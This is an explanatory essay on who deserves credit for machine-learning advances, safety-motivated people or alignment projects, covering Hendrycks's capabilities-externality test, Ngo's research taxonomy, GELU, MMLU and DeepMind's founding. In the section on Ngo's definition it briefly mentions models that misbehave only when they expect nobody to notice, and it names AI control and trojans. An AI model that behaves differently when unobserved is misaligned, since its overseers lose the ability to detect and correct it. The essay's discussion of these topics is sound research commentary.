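# Who gets credit for machine-learning advances: people who care about AI safety, or alignment research?

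## The worry that safety research speeds up AI, and two ways of assigning credit

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By 2022, researchers in the field were warning that some of this work could make such harm more likely. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, which attracts users, money and further research. AI then advances faster, and researchers have less time to make it safe.

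*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research is research whose main effect is to make systems able to do more. An *alignment project* is research whose stated purpose is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term *capabilities externality* for an advance in capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. The word "externality" comes from economics, where it means a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.

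Such a side effect does not by itself make the work a mistake. Hendrycks and many of his critics share the aim of *differential progress*, which means advancing safety by more than capabilities so that the balance between them improves. Safety can get better in absolute terms while the balance gets worse. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, describes early 2026 in roughly this way, saying that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The post's graphs illustrate its author's intuition and are not based on data.

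Whether a piece of work sped up AI also depends on what would have happened without it. Its *counterfactual contribution* is the difference between that and what did happen. A method that every laboratory uses may have a small counterfactual contribution if three other groups were about to publish it.

### Credit by person, by project and by effect

People who worry that safety research speeds up AI point to past advances with some tie to AI safety. Credit for these advances can be assigned by person or by project. A *safety-motivated researcher* is someone who cares about severe risks from AI, whatever they are working on. Assigning credit by person counts everything such a researcher produces as a contribution from the safety community. Assigning it by project counts only work with a stated alignment purpose, regardless of the researchers' private views.

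Suppose Anna, who believes that AI could wipe out humanity, works for a company that transcribes telephone calls and finds a way to train speech models with 10 per cent less computation. Other companies copy the method, and within a year developers of language models use it too. The safety community has sped up AI if we assign credit by person, but not if we assign it by project, because the project was not alignment work and the company wanted cheaper training regardless of Anna's beliefs. If Ben, who finds talk of AI risk silly, had instead discovered the same method while working on an alignment project, safety research would get credit by project but not by person.

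If Anna's case is typical, less alignment research would not have slowed AI progress, and the useful advice is about where safety-motivated people should work. If Ben's is typical, the useful advice is about which alignment projects to run and what to publish from them.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the warning about externalities, is an example of the difficulty. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* profiles Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, as an AI safety researcher who has also developed methods used in state-of-the-art models. One such method is the GELU activation function, a component of neural networks.

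We can also assign credit by effect, looking only at what the work changed and ignoring both the person and the project. By that test Anna and Ben did the same thing, since in both stories developers train models 10 per cent more cheaply. This is the only one of these tests that bears directly on how much time is left. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the work. If a rival group was a month away from the same method, Anna and Ben each moved the field forward by about a month.

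### Ngo's definition of alignment research, and the replies

Assigning credit by project works only if one can tell alignment projects from other research. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls the concept of alignment research and its contrast with capabilities research fairly confused. He thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" are good terms for describing AI systems but poor ones for classifying research.

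Ngo argues that sorting research by its effects fails because effects are hard to foresee and good research often links subjects that nobody expected to be linked. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and found principles that apply to all life. Ngo's examples from AI include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which output is better, and interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. He expects interpretability to let people inspect a model's thinking and also to help them get more capable behaviour from it.

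Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they will consider useless or harmful. Most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task in a way unlikely to generalise far. Ngo calls this applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities, so he considers the published head counts of "capabilities researchers" very misleading.

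In place of effects he proposes two properties of the research itself. One is attention to the worst case: most machine-learning work raises average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent rare misbehaviour, which may appear only when a model expects nobody to notice. The other is a scientific approach, and in particular the study of what goes on inside a model (he borrows the word "cognitivist" from psychology) as opposed to the study of its outward behaviour. Together they give a grid, which Ngo fills in with central examples:

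| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling, at the top left, means training larger models on more data. Agent foundations, at the bottom right, is the mathematical study of what makes something a goal-directed agent. Fields between them include scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot check unaided, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model with bad goals. Research near the top left counts as capabilities research and research near the bottom right as alignment research, with a spectrum between them. Ngo concedes that the placement of each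 field is subjective.

A critic in the comments preferred to define research by its motive. By that definition, you are doing alignment research if you mainly aim to make AIs aligned, and capabilities research if you mainly aim to make them more capable. The critic cared less about classifying research than about getting people to switch from capabilities to alignment, and wanted those who wake up thinking about how to design a training run that produces human-level AI to think instead about whether the result would be aligned.

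Ngo answered with cases that are awkward for the motive definition. Many interpretability researchers simply want to know how neural networks work. Other people might train a frontier model to study it for the sake of alignment, and the motive definition would count that training run as alignment research. Ngo was willing to bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. He also argued that scientists should judge the work and not the reasons behind it, since breakthroughs have often come from people whom established scientists disliked. A definition that amounts to "research by people with the right motivations" makes it easy to favour the in-group, and Ngo feared that grants would go to people who express the right shibboleths. Under that definition, he noted, someone could read every paper by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, and still not know whether Olah was an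 alignment researcher.

The critic conceded little, replying that research done out of pure curiosity is basic science and belongs in neither category. The critic also argued that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects, because people usually state them, and that researchers can judge their own even more easily. But the critic wanted grantmakers to base funding on whether a proposal looks useful, not on motives. Another commenter rejected the example itself, calling Olah's work interesting but close to irrelevant to alignment, and attributed this to motivation. Ngo and a commenter also disagreed about hiring. For an interpretability team, Ngo would prefer someone fascinated by neural networks to someone who cared deeply about AI going well but found the networks dull. The commenter would choose the latter, arguing that people who aim to do useful work end up doing more of it.

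A later reviewer of the post agreed with Ngo's general direction but would change his axes. The reviewer asks whether research explains underlying mechanisms or only records trends, and whether a method still works when even one failure is unacceptable. Research that only records trends, or that relies on fixing failures as they occur, is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough for alignment.

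Much of this dispute arises because people want a definition for different purposes. Motive is a sensible guide for a researcher deciding what to do next, but a poor one for a stranger reading the paper. Ngo's grid suits someone choosing among fields, but it is little help in deciding who is responsible for a particular result, and RLHF sits in the middle of its top row. A project's stated purpose works better than either for assigning credit afterward, because it is usually on record, but it can still mislead. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, a historical essay, argues that three leading companies (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) distorted the idea of alignment research until it served to make models more capable. If that is right, a stated alignment purpose is evidence of what a project was for but does not settle the question.

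### Hendrycks's test for externalities

Hendrycks would settle the question by measuring capabilities as well as safety. He and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They imagine a researcher who wants to improve on model A by some measure of safety. Models B and C both score better than A on that measure, but only C is also more capable. C's extra capability is the externality. It makes C's effect on overall safety less clear than B's, because more capable systems can be safer or more dangerous.

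In their test, the researcher measures how far a method improves a safety metric, and then how it affects some correlate of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify. Many safety metrics rise with capability anyway, so the comparison has to account for that. Let *c* be a model's capability score, *s* its safety score, and *f(c)* the safety score that ordinary models of that capability reach. If a method takes a model from *c₀* to *c₁* and leaves it with safety score *s₁*, the differential gain is *s₁ − f(c₁)* and the capabilities externality is *c₁ − c₀*. A method that only moves a model along the trend line *f* has a differential gain of zero, however much the model's safety score rises.

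Anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, illustrates this. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be better at it, so one could claim safety progress by building a better classifier. But Hendrycks and Mazeika plot methods that improve detection without a matching rise in accuracy. Even if the trend continued to perfect accuracy, detection would reach only about 88 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50, so better classifiers alone would not solve the problem.

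Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, go through safety research problem by problem and analyse how progress on each could affect general capabilities. The main verdicts of Woodside and Hendrycks, as of June 2022, were these:

| Field | Externality? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Largely avoidable | Most methods extract better warnings from a fixed model |
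| Adversarial robustness in vision (resisting images designed to fool a model) | Easy to avoid | Nearly all methods leave ordinary accuracy no better, and some sharply reduce it |
| Calibration (matching stated confidence to actual accuracy) | None by default | Many methods leave the model's accuracy unchanged |
| Trojans (hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) | Unlikely | The attacks are too specific to transfer |
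| Transparency | None so far | Its findings had not helped anyone improve a model |
| Honesty | Avoidable with care | Lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in a model |
| Adversarial text examples written by people | Apparently yes | They seem to improve general capabilities |
| Learning people's preferences about tasks | Yes | People prefer smarter models |
| Scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute) | Possibly | They concern general capabilities directly |

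Preferences are the important failure because RLHF trains models on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that developers often present people's preferences about summaries, answers and code as "human values", when training on them can amount to making a model more intelligent in general. They want researchers to model lasting values such as friendship and knowledge instead. Truthfulness is a mixed case because researchers can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest, and greater accuracy is a gain in capabilities.

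Most of the verdicts in the table rest on argument and the record up to 2022, not on a measured *f(c)* for each field. The verdict on transparency is the most open to doubt, since Ngo, two years later, listed interpretability among the fields that plausibly will advance capabilities. For conceptual work, there may be nothing to measure. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) states, in a filled-in checklist on the balance between safety and capabilities, that it hastens AI only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. This is probably true, but the paper asserts it without testing it.

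Some alignment researchers reject the strict version of the rule, which says safety research should barely advance capabilities. They argue that a project that advances safety by ten units and capabilities by one is better than a project that advances safety by one unit and capabilities by none. They would score a project as its safety progress minus some multiple of the time by which it hastens advanced AI. Hendrycks agrees that projects should ultimately be judged on the balance between safety and capabilities. But he defends the strict version as a working rule, because commercial pressure and motivated reasoning will otherwise lead researchers to decide that their own trade-offs are good.

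Hendrycks and his opponents also count different things as externalities. His opponents think honesty research has a large externality because a model that stops asserting falsehoods is far easier to sell. Hendrycks replies that commercial value is not general capability. His concept is easier to measure, but theirs is closer to the original worry that AI speeds up partly through money and users.

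### Soares's request to stop

Nate Soares, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, calls pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023). Soares, who at the time led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the alignment problem, believes that everyone will die if people build human-level AI before they understand what they are doing. Even so, he addresses the request only to people who push the frontier directly and for its own sake, and he exempts those for whom it is "a mournful negative externality to alignment research".

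A commenter asked whether that distinction was worth making and gave an example. The makers of AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 pursue tasks on its own, may have got the idea from the published results of ARC Evals, a team that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. Others were already building similar tools, so the commenter's rough counterfactual estimate was that the evaluation had brought such programs forward by no more than a few weeks, while its benefits seemed strong.

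Soares answered that he was making a basic point about people who directly and deliberately advance the frontier. He wrote that plenty of alignment research may be entangled with capabilities, and that some people make trade-offs he would not, but that the request was not meant for them. He admitted that some people who simply want to do capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment. Another commenter thought this left the request with no audience, since anyone reading it would claim to be exempt. The reply was that many people see faster AI as a benefit and would not feel they needed an excuse.

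Soares classifies work by its purpose, whether or not the researcher worries about AI. His request applies to a safety-motivated researcher who sets out to advance the frontier for its own sake as much as to a colleague who has never thought about the risk. His distinction also doesn't account for how much a project speeds up AI, so an exempt project could speed it up more than one covered by the request.

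Person, purpose and effect can therefore come apart in any given advance, and each needs its own evidence. Four questions apply to every case:

- **Who did it?** Did the people involved care about severe risks from AI at the time?
- **For what stated purpose?** What reason did they give when they did the work, as opposed to years afterwards?
- **What did it change?** How much did it add to capabilities, and how much to safety?
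- **Who else was close to it?** How soon would someone else have produced the same result?

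## The GELU activation function and the MMLU benchmark

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the Gaussian Error Linear Unit (GELU), a small component of neural networks, in June 2016. Hendrycks later co-wrote the externality test described above, but as of September 2024 his most cited paper was still the GELU paper. He also led the work on MMLU and MATH, two tests that developers have widely used to compare language models.

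### What an activation function does

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each sum. Without this function, a network of a hundred layers could do no more than a network of one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

In 2016 most networks used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU multiplies each input by a probability instead:

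GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Φ(x), the standard normal distribution function, gives the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at or below x. For x = 1 the probability is 0.841, so GELU gives 0.841 where ReLU gives 1. For x = −1 the probability is 0.159 and GELU gives −0.159. For x = −2 it is 0.023 and GELU gives −0.046. ReLU gives 0 for both negative inputs. GELU lets a little of a negative signal through, fades it out as the input becomes more negative, and has no sharp corner at zero.

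*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives the formula from dropout, a technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. In the paper's variant, a value x is kept with probability Φ(x), so large values are usually kept and very negative ones rarely are. The average result is x · Φ(x), which is GELU. Hendrycks has since described the idea more casually, saying that ReLU's corner looked too sharp to him and that he thought smooth things had generally worked better in machine learning.

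### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel compared GELU with ReLU and the exponential linear unit (ELU), a recent alternative that, like GELU, allows negative outputs. The table gives the median percentage of test cases that each network got wrong over three to five runs.

| Task | GELU | ReLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech in tweets | 12.57 | 12.67 | 12.91 |
| Recognising speech sounds (TIMIT) | 29.3 | 29.5 | 29.6 |
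| Classifying photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 7.89 | 8.16 | 8.41 |
| Classifying photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.74 | 21.77 | 22.98 |

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the GELU networks also tended to fit the training data best, and they were clearly better at compressing and reconstructing images.

GELU won every comparison in the table, but not by much. Its largest gain over ReLU, on CIFAR-100, removed about one error in twenty. On the 500 test tweets, the gap was a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to mean much. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), by Ramachandran, Zoph and Le at Google Brain, later repeated the CIFAR comparisons on three other networks. GELU was ahead of ReLU by at most half a percentage point, and on one network the two tied on CIFAR-10.

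### Adoption in language models, and the move to gated layers

The original Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models build on, used ReLU. GELU spread with BERT, a Transformer from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues reported in *BERT* (2018) that the model set records on eleven language tasks, and they attributed the results to a training method that lets it use the words on both sides of a gap. The original BERT code used GELU, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). *MoEfication* (2021) lists GPT as another GELU model, and the Singapore Conference on AI's biography *Dr Dan Hendrycks* adds GPT-3 and Vision Transformers.

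The next improvement changed the layer around the activation function. An ordinary feed-forward layer in a Transformer computes f(xW)W₂, where x is a list of numbers, W and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and f is the activation function. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried gated layers, which compute (f(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂. The extra table V produces a second set of weighted sums, and the layer multiplies each sum by the matching output of f, which controls how much of it gets through. Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced such gates in 2016 for a different type of network.

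Shazeer named the layer ReGLU when f is ReLU, GEGLU when f is GELU, and SwiGLU when f is Swish. Swish is x · σ(x), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. He trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to fill in missing text. To keep computation equal, he cut the gated layers from 3,072 units to 2,048. The scores below are log-perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts the missing text, so lower is better.

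| Layer | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

GELU's early lead over ReLU disappeared by the end of training. Almost three-quarters of the gain from ReLU to GEGLU (0.032 of 0.044) came from adding a gate with plain ReLU in it, and even a gate with no activation function beat GELU. Within a gate, GELU and Swish did somewhat better than ReLU and finished within 0.003 of each other, a difference that could easily be chance because Shazeer ran the full training only once per version. He did not explain the gains and credited them to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for them as poorly understood.

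In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Google researchers Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) then re-tested a long list of proposed changes to the Transformer. Most did not help, but SwiGLU and GEGLU did, without slowing the model. The check was not independent, since Shazeer was a co-author and the team used the T5 code.

Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama adopted SwiGLU, while the open models Falcon and MPT stayed with GELU and Meta's OPT used ReLU. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used variant in recent language models. Among newer models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 uses SwiGLU and Google's Gemma uses a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). GELU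 is still in use, but the biography in Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* looks out of date in calling it the most-used activation in state-of-the-art models. Hendrycks himself is more careful and names both GELU and SiLU (the basic form of Swish) as the main choices.

### What would have been lost without GELU

Other researchers published close substitutes for GELU before BERT existed. In February 2017, eight months after GELU, Elfwing and colleagues (2017) proposed the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU), x · σ(x), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They say they developed it from a type of network they had used for classification in 2015 and for reinforcement learning in 2016.

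In October 2017 Ramachandran and colleagues found the same family of functions by automated search. Their program built candidates from simple pieces such as sums, squares and sines, trained a small image classifier with each one, and either ranked them by accuracy or used the results to choose new candidates. They named the best one, x · σ(βx), Swish. With β = 1 it is SiLU, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. GELU is between the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel give x · σ(1.702x) as a quick approximation to GELU. At 1, −1 and −2 it equals 0.846, −0.154 and −0.064, close to GELU's own values.

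Each team found that its own function performed better. Hendrycks and Gimpel report that SiLU did worse than GELU, though usually better than ReLU and ELU. Ramachandran and colleagues report that Swish beat GELU on eight of nine models and tied on the ninth. Sources also disagree somewhat about credit. Hendrycks says that he and Gimpel coined SiLU in the GELU paper, whereas *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Elfwing and colleagues with the function and the Google team with the name Swish. The Google team knew of GELU and used it as a baseline, so its search is weaker evidence of independent discovery than Elfwing's work. But both substitutes were public at least a year before BERT, and the field is crowded, with 400 activation functions covered in *Three Decades of Activations* (2024).

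If nobody had found a smooth replacement, developers would have kept ReLU, and researchers disagree about how much that would have hurt performance. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), once each with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, and got very similar results. They concede that GELU and SiLU were sometimes slightly ahead, but say that slightly longer training can close the gap. They had a reason to favour ReLU, which produces many zeros and so lets a computer skip calculations when it runs the finished model.

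*ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports a less favourable result for ReLU, which lagged throughout training in a comparison of models of the same size. However, simply squaring ReLU's output brought it very close to SwiGLU by the end. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also found ReLU clearly worse in a small model, where the functions that beat it included softplus, a smoothed ReLU that is older than GELU. In either case, developers unhappy with ReLU would have had an alternative.

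Activation functions may have mattered more for the image classifiers of 2017 than for language models. Ramachandran and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish in two networks and raised their accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points. For comparison, a year of work on network design had gained 1.3 points. It seems that language models would be about as good without GELU, because BERT and GPT could have used Swish, or kept ReLU and trained for slightly longer. GELU may have encouraged other people to look for smooth functions, but nobody has measured that.

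Hendrycks attributes most progress to data and computing power, and little to architecture. He says that when his team compared open-weight models, computing power had a correlation of roughly 95 per cent with benchmark performance. He guesses that the main architectural change since the Transformer improved efficiency by about 30 per cent, which is small next to a tenfold increase in computing power.

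### Hendrycks's motives in 2016

Hendrycks was already planning to work on AI safety when he came up with GELU. In a September 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalls that the GELU paper was his first, from his first internship. He wanted to show that he could "learn the ropes" before he got into "the safety stuff", and he came across the function in the first week. He then decided he had shown he could do capabilities research, and says he has focused on safety ever since.

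Nothing in the GELU paper concerns safety. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend the function for its accuracy and speculate that its curvature helps networks fit complicated patterns. The closest they come to a safety result is a test with increasing noise added to images of digits. GELU networks were at least as robust to the noise as networks using other functions, which they present as another advantage of GELU.

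A second paper from 2016 supports Hendrycks's account of his motives, which he gave eight years later and could have misremembered. Four months after GELU, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) released *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, from the same Chicago institute that hosted the internship. It addresses the problem that classifiers can be confidently wrong. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, it named a digit with 91 per cent confidence. They give the example of a medical diagnosis system that fails to pass difficult cases to a doctor, and describe knowing when a model is in error as "of great concern to AI Safety".

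Their method flags an input if a classifier assigns an unusually low probability to its top answer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's confidence averaged 80 per cent when it was wrong, but tended to be higher when it was right. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection 100, the method scored 93 at spotting the classifier's mistakes and 96 at spotting images from outside its training data. It did much worse on some language tasks, scoring only 61 at telling words in blogs from words in the newspaper text that the model had trained on.

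The method only reads the outputs of a finished classifier, so it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. By the test that Hendrycks later proposed, this is a safety gain with no capabilities externality. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the paper with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method as still hard to beat. Several of the networks in the experiments used GELU, so this safety project drew on some capabilities work.

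If credit goes by person, the safety community gets both papers, but if it goes by project, safety research gets only the one on detecting errors, which did nothing to speed up AI. Anyone who cites GELU as an example of safety research speeding up AI therefore has to assign credit by person. Even then, the safety community may be getting too much credit, because Gimpel co-wrote the paper and neither of the 2016 papers gives his personal views on severe risks from AI.

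Hendrycks's later career is harder to classify. He took his doctorate at Berkeley with a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In 2023 he organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed. He also became an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Time reports that the newsletter of his Center for AI Safety had warned that a new Musk company would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed a senior employee to ask about xAI's approach to safety, which led to his recruitment. He told the magazine that the warning still stood and that competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor".

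### What MMLU and MATH measure

Hendrycks and six colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The benchmark has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary school to professional level. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US licensing exam for psychologists. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) puts the test set at about 14,000 questions with four possible answers each, so a model that guesses will score about 25 per cent. Hendrycks estimates that test-takers at the 95th percentile in each subject would have a combined score of about 90 per cent. He recalls that ordinary people recruited online scored 30 to 40 per cent.

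MMLU grew out of a benchmark for ethical understanding. Models had started to do fairly well on that benchmark, and Hendrycks wanted harder cases. He gathered roughly 2,000 questions on tort and criminal law, then decided to include almost any exam that people sit. He was also dissatisfied with the existing language tests, which new models beat every few months. He thought academics habitually understated what models could do, and that this was one reason ChatGPT surprised so many people. Hendrycks led MMLU and was motivated by safety, but it doesn't count as an alignment project because he aimed to measure capabilities accurately.

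Models did worst on the scientific and mathematical subjects, and this led to MATH in 2021. MATH has 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, including a training set of 7,500. Unlike MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the problems require the model to work out an answer and put it in a box.

### How developers used the benchmarks

Developers soon used MMLU to show that one model was better than another. Google's *UL2* (2022), for example, reports 39.2 per cent for the company's new model against 27.5 to 36.9 for three earlier ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues used MMLU to check whether GELU mattered. They gave the Falcon model different activation functions and trained it further, and it scored 27.7 per cent with GELU and 27.9 with ReLU. Both scores are barely better than guessing, so they are weak evidence about GELU's effect.

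By September 2024 the best models scored in the high 80s on MMLU. Hendrycks said then that some developers try hard to raise their scores and may train on similar questions. He doubted that the leading companies' models had just memorised the answers, since the subjects that were difficult for models two years earlier were still the difficult ones. He believes that developers do train on MATH's 7,500 training problems, because models had learned to box their answers. He doesn't object, since that is what a training set is for. He thinks collecting a similar set would cost a company several million dollars.

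Whether MMLU counts as a contribution to capabilities depends on how people use it. Publishing a test can change what developers work on next, particularly if customers and investors compare companies by the score, though it does not change what existing models can do. Hendrycks has discussed two uses of MMLU that are both capabilities research. He has described it as a guide for frontier development, and he expected that even after the best models had mastered it, people would use it to find ways of reaching the same score with less computation.

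Safety research needs these measurements too, including for Hendrycks's own externality test. A developer that wants to improve its models will also find something to measure them with. Hendrycks says his team assembled MMLU by copying and pasting for about a month, which any well-staffed group could have done.

On the other hand, no other group had built a comparable test. Language researchers at first disliked MMLU because they thought it would reward memorising the internet over understanding English, and it outlasted most of its rivals by years. This suggests that a similar test might have taken noticeably longer to appear without Hendrycks, and that MMLU's counterfactual contribution was larger than GELU's. It is much less clear how much MMLU sped up AI, rather than showing people how fast AI was already advancing. MATH has a stronger claim to have advanced capabilities, because developers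 could train their models directly on its training problems. But this mostly saved them money, and the leading companies could have afforded to pay for their own problems.

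## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

People motivated by AI safety have founded companies as well as invented techniques. Shane Legg publicly warned about advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Elon Musk and Sam Altman did the same before helping to found OpenAI in 2015. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff, several of them known for safety work, left and founded Anthropic. If credit goes to people who care about safety, rather than to alignment research, these companies are probably the safety community's largest contribution to capabilities.

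### Legg's warnings before DeepMind

Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), on how an ideal agent would behave in an environment it knows nothing about. The thesis ends with a discussion of what machines far more intelligent than people would mean for the world. It won him a 10,000 Canadian dollar prize named after the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

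On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes the last of its 43 slides, which listed three assumptions about the early 2020s. Desktop computers would reach a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of neural network. And scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

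Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. But there would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the term used at the time for AI that is reliably safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

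Wood considered two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which looked very hard because groups all over the world were working independently. The other was to find reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless given the progress Legg had described.

Legg described a different plan on his blog in 2009. The LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes the main passage. Legg thought the Singularity Institute wanted a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system, which he compared to betting everything on one badly constrained horse. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began making serious progress, the focus would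 shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

Before DeepMind existed, Legg had proposed to pursue capabilities first and do most of the safety work later. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, he justified this order by saying that it was hard to make something safe without understanding what it was or how it would work, and that abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. In the same interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated the remark when Google bought the company. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also feared that if the mainstream came to worry about AI, large companies and governments might panic in secret and start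 an arms race.

### How DeepMind found its first investors

Legg and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, were researchers at University College London. They met at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

Most investors turned DeepMind down. In Tremendous' post *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an angel investor considers this reasonable because the company had no product or revenue. Hassabis later recalled that finding the first money was very hard.

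Much of the help came from people connected with AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute and probably the best-known writer on the danger, ran an annual AI conference that the investor Peter Thiel paid for. Hassabis met Thiel there, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect the company to Thiel and with inspiring one of its founders.

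Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and had spent a year preparing for the meeting. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

Two other DeepMind investors were concerned about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later funded much safety research, invested in the second and third funding rounds through his fund and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Musk also bought shares, and said in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. But LittleSis also lists the Hong Kong venture firm Horizons Ventures as an owner, so the company did not depend only on people worried about risk.

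Thiel's early money probably mattered most, because so few others were offering any. Without Yudkowsky's conference, Hassabis would have needed another way to reach Thiel, and he might well have found one, since he had prepared for a year. There is no good way to tell whether the conference saved DeepMind some months or kept the company from failing.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for roughly $500 million. TBPN Digest reports that the founders made safety a formal condition of the sale. Google would not use the technology in weapons, and an independent committee would oversee any deployment of AGI. Mallaby concedes that Hassabis has since fallen short of the military commitment.

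Legg's influence also seems to have declined. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that Hassabis had almost all the executive power by then and that Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently set up two teams, one for the technical safety of AGI and a secretive AGI team that trained AIs to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds. Some staff nicknamed the second the "danger team". Both teams took AGI more seriously than most of DeepMind did, and both had trouble recruiting. This arrangement closely resembles Legg's 2009 plan, which had a capabilities team and a safety team in the same organization.

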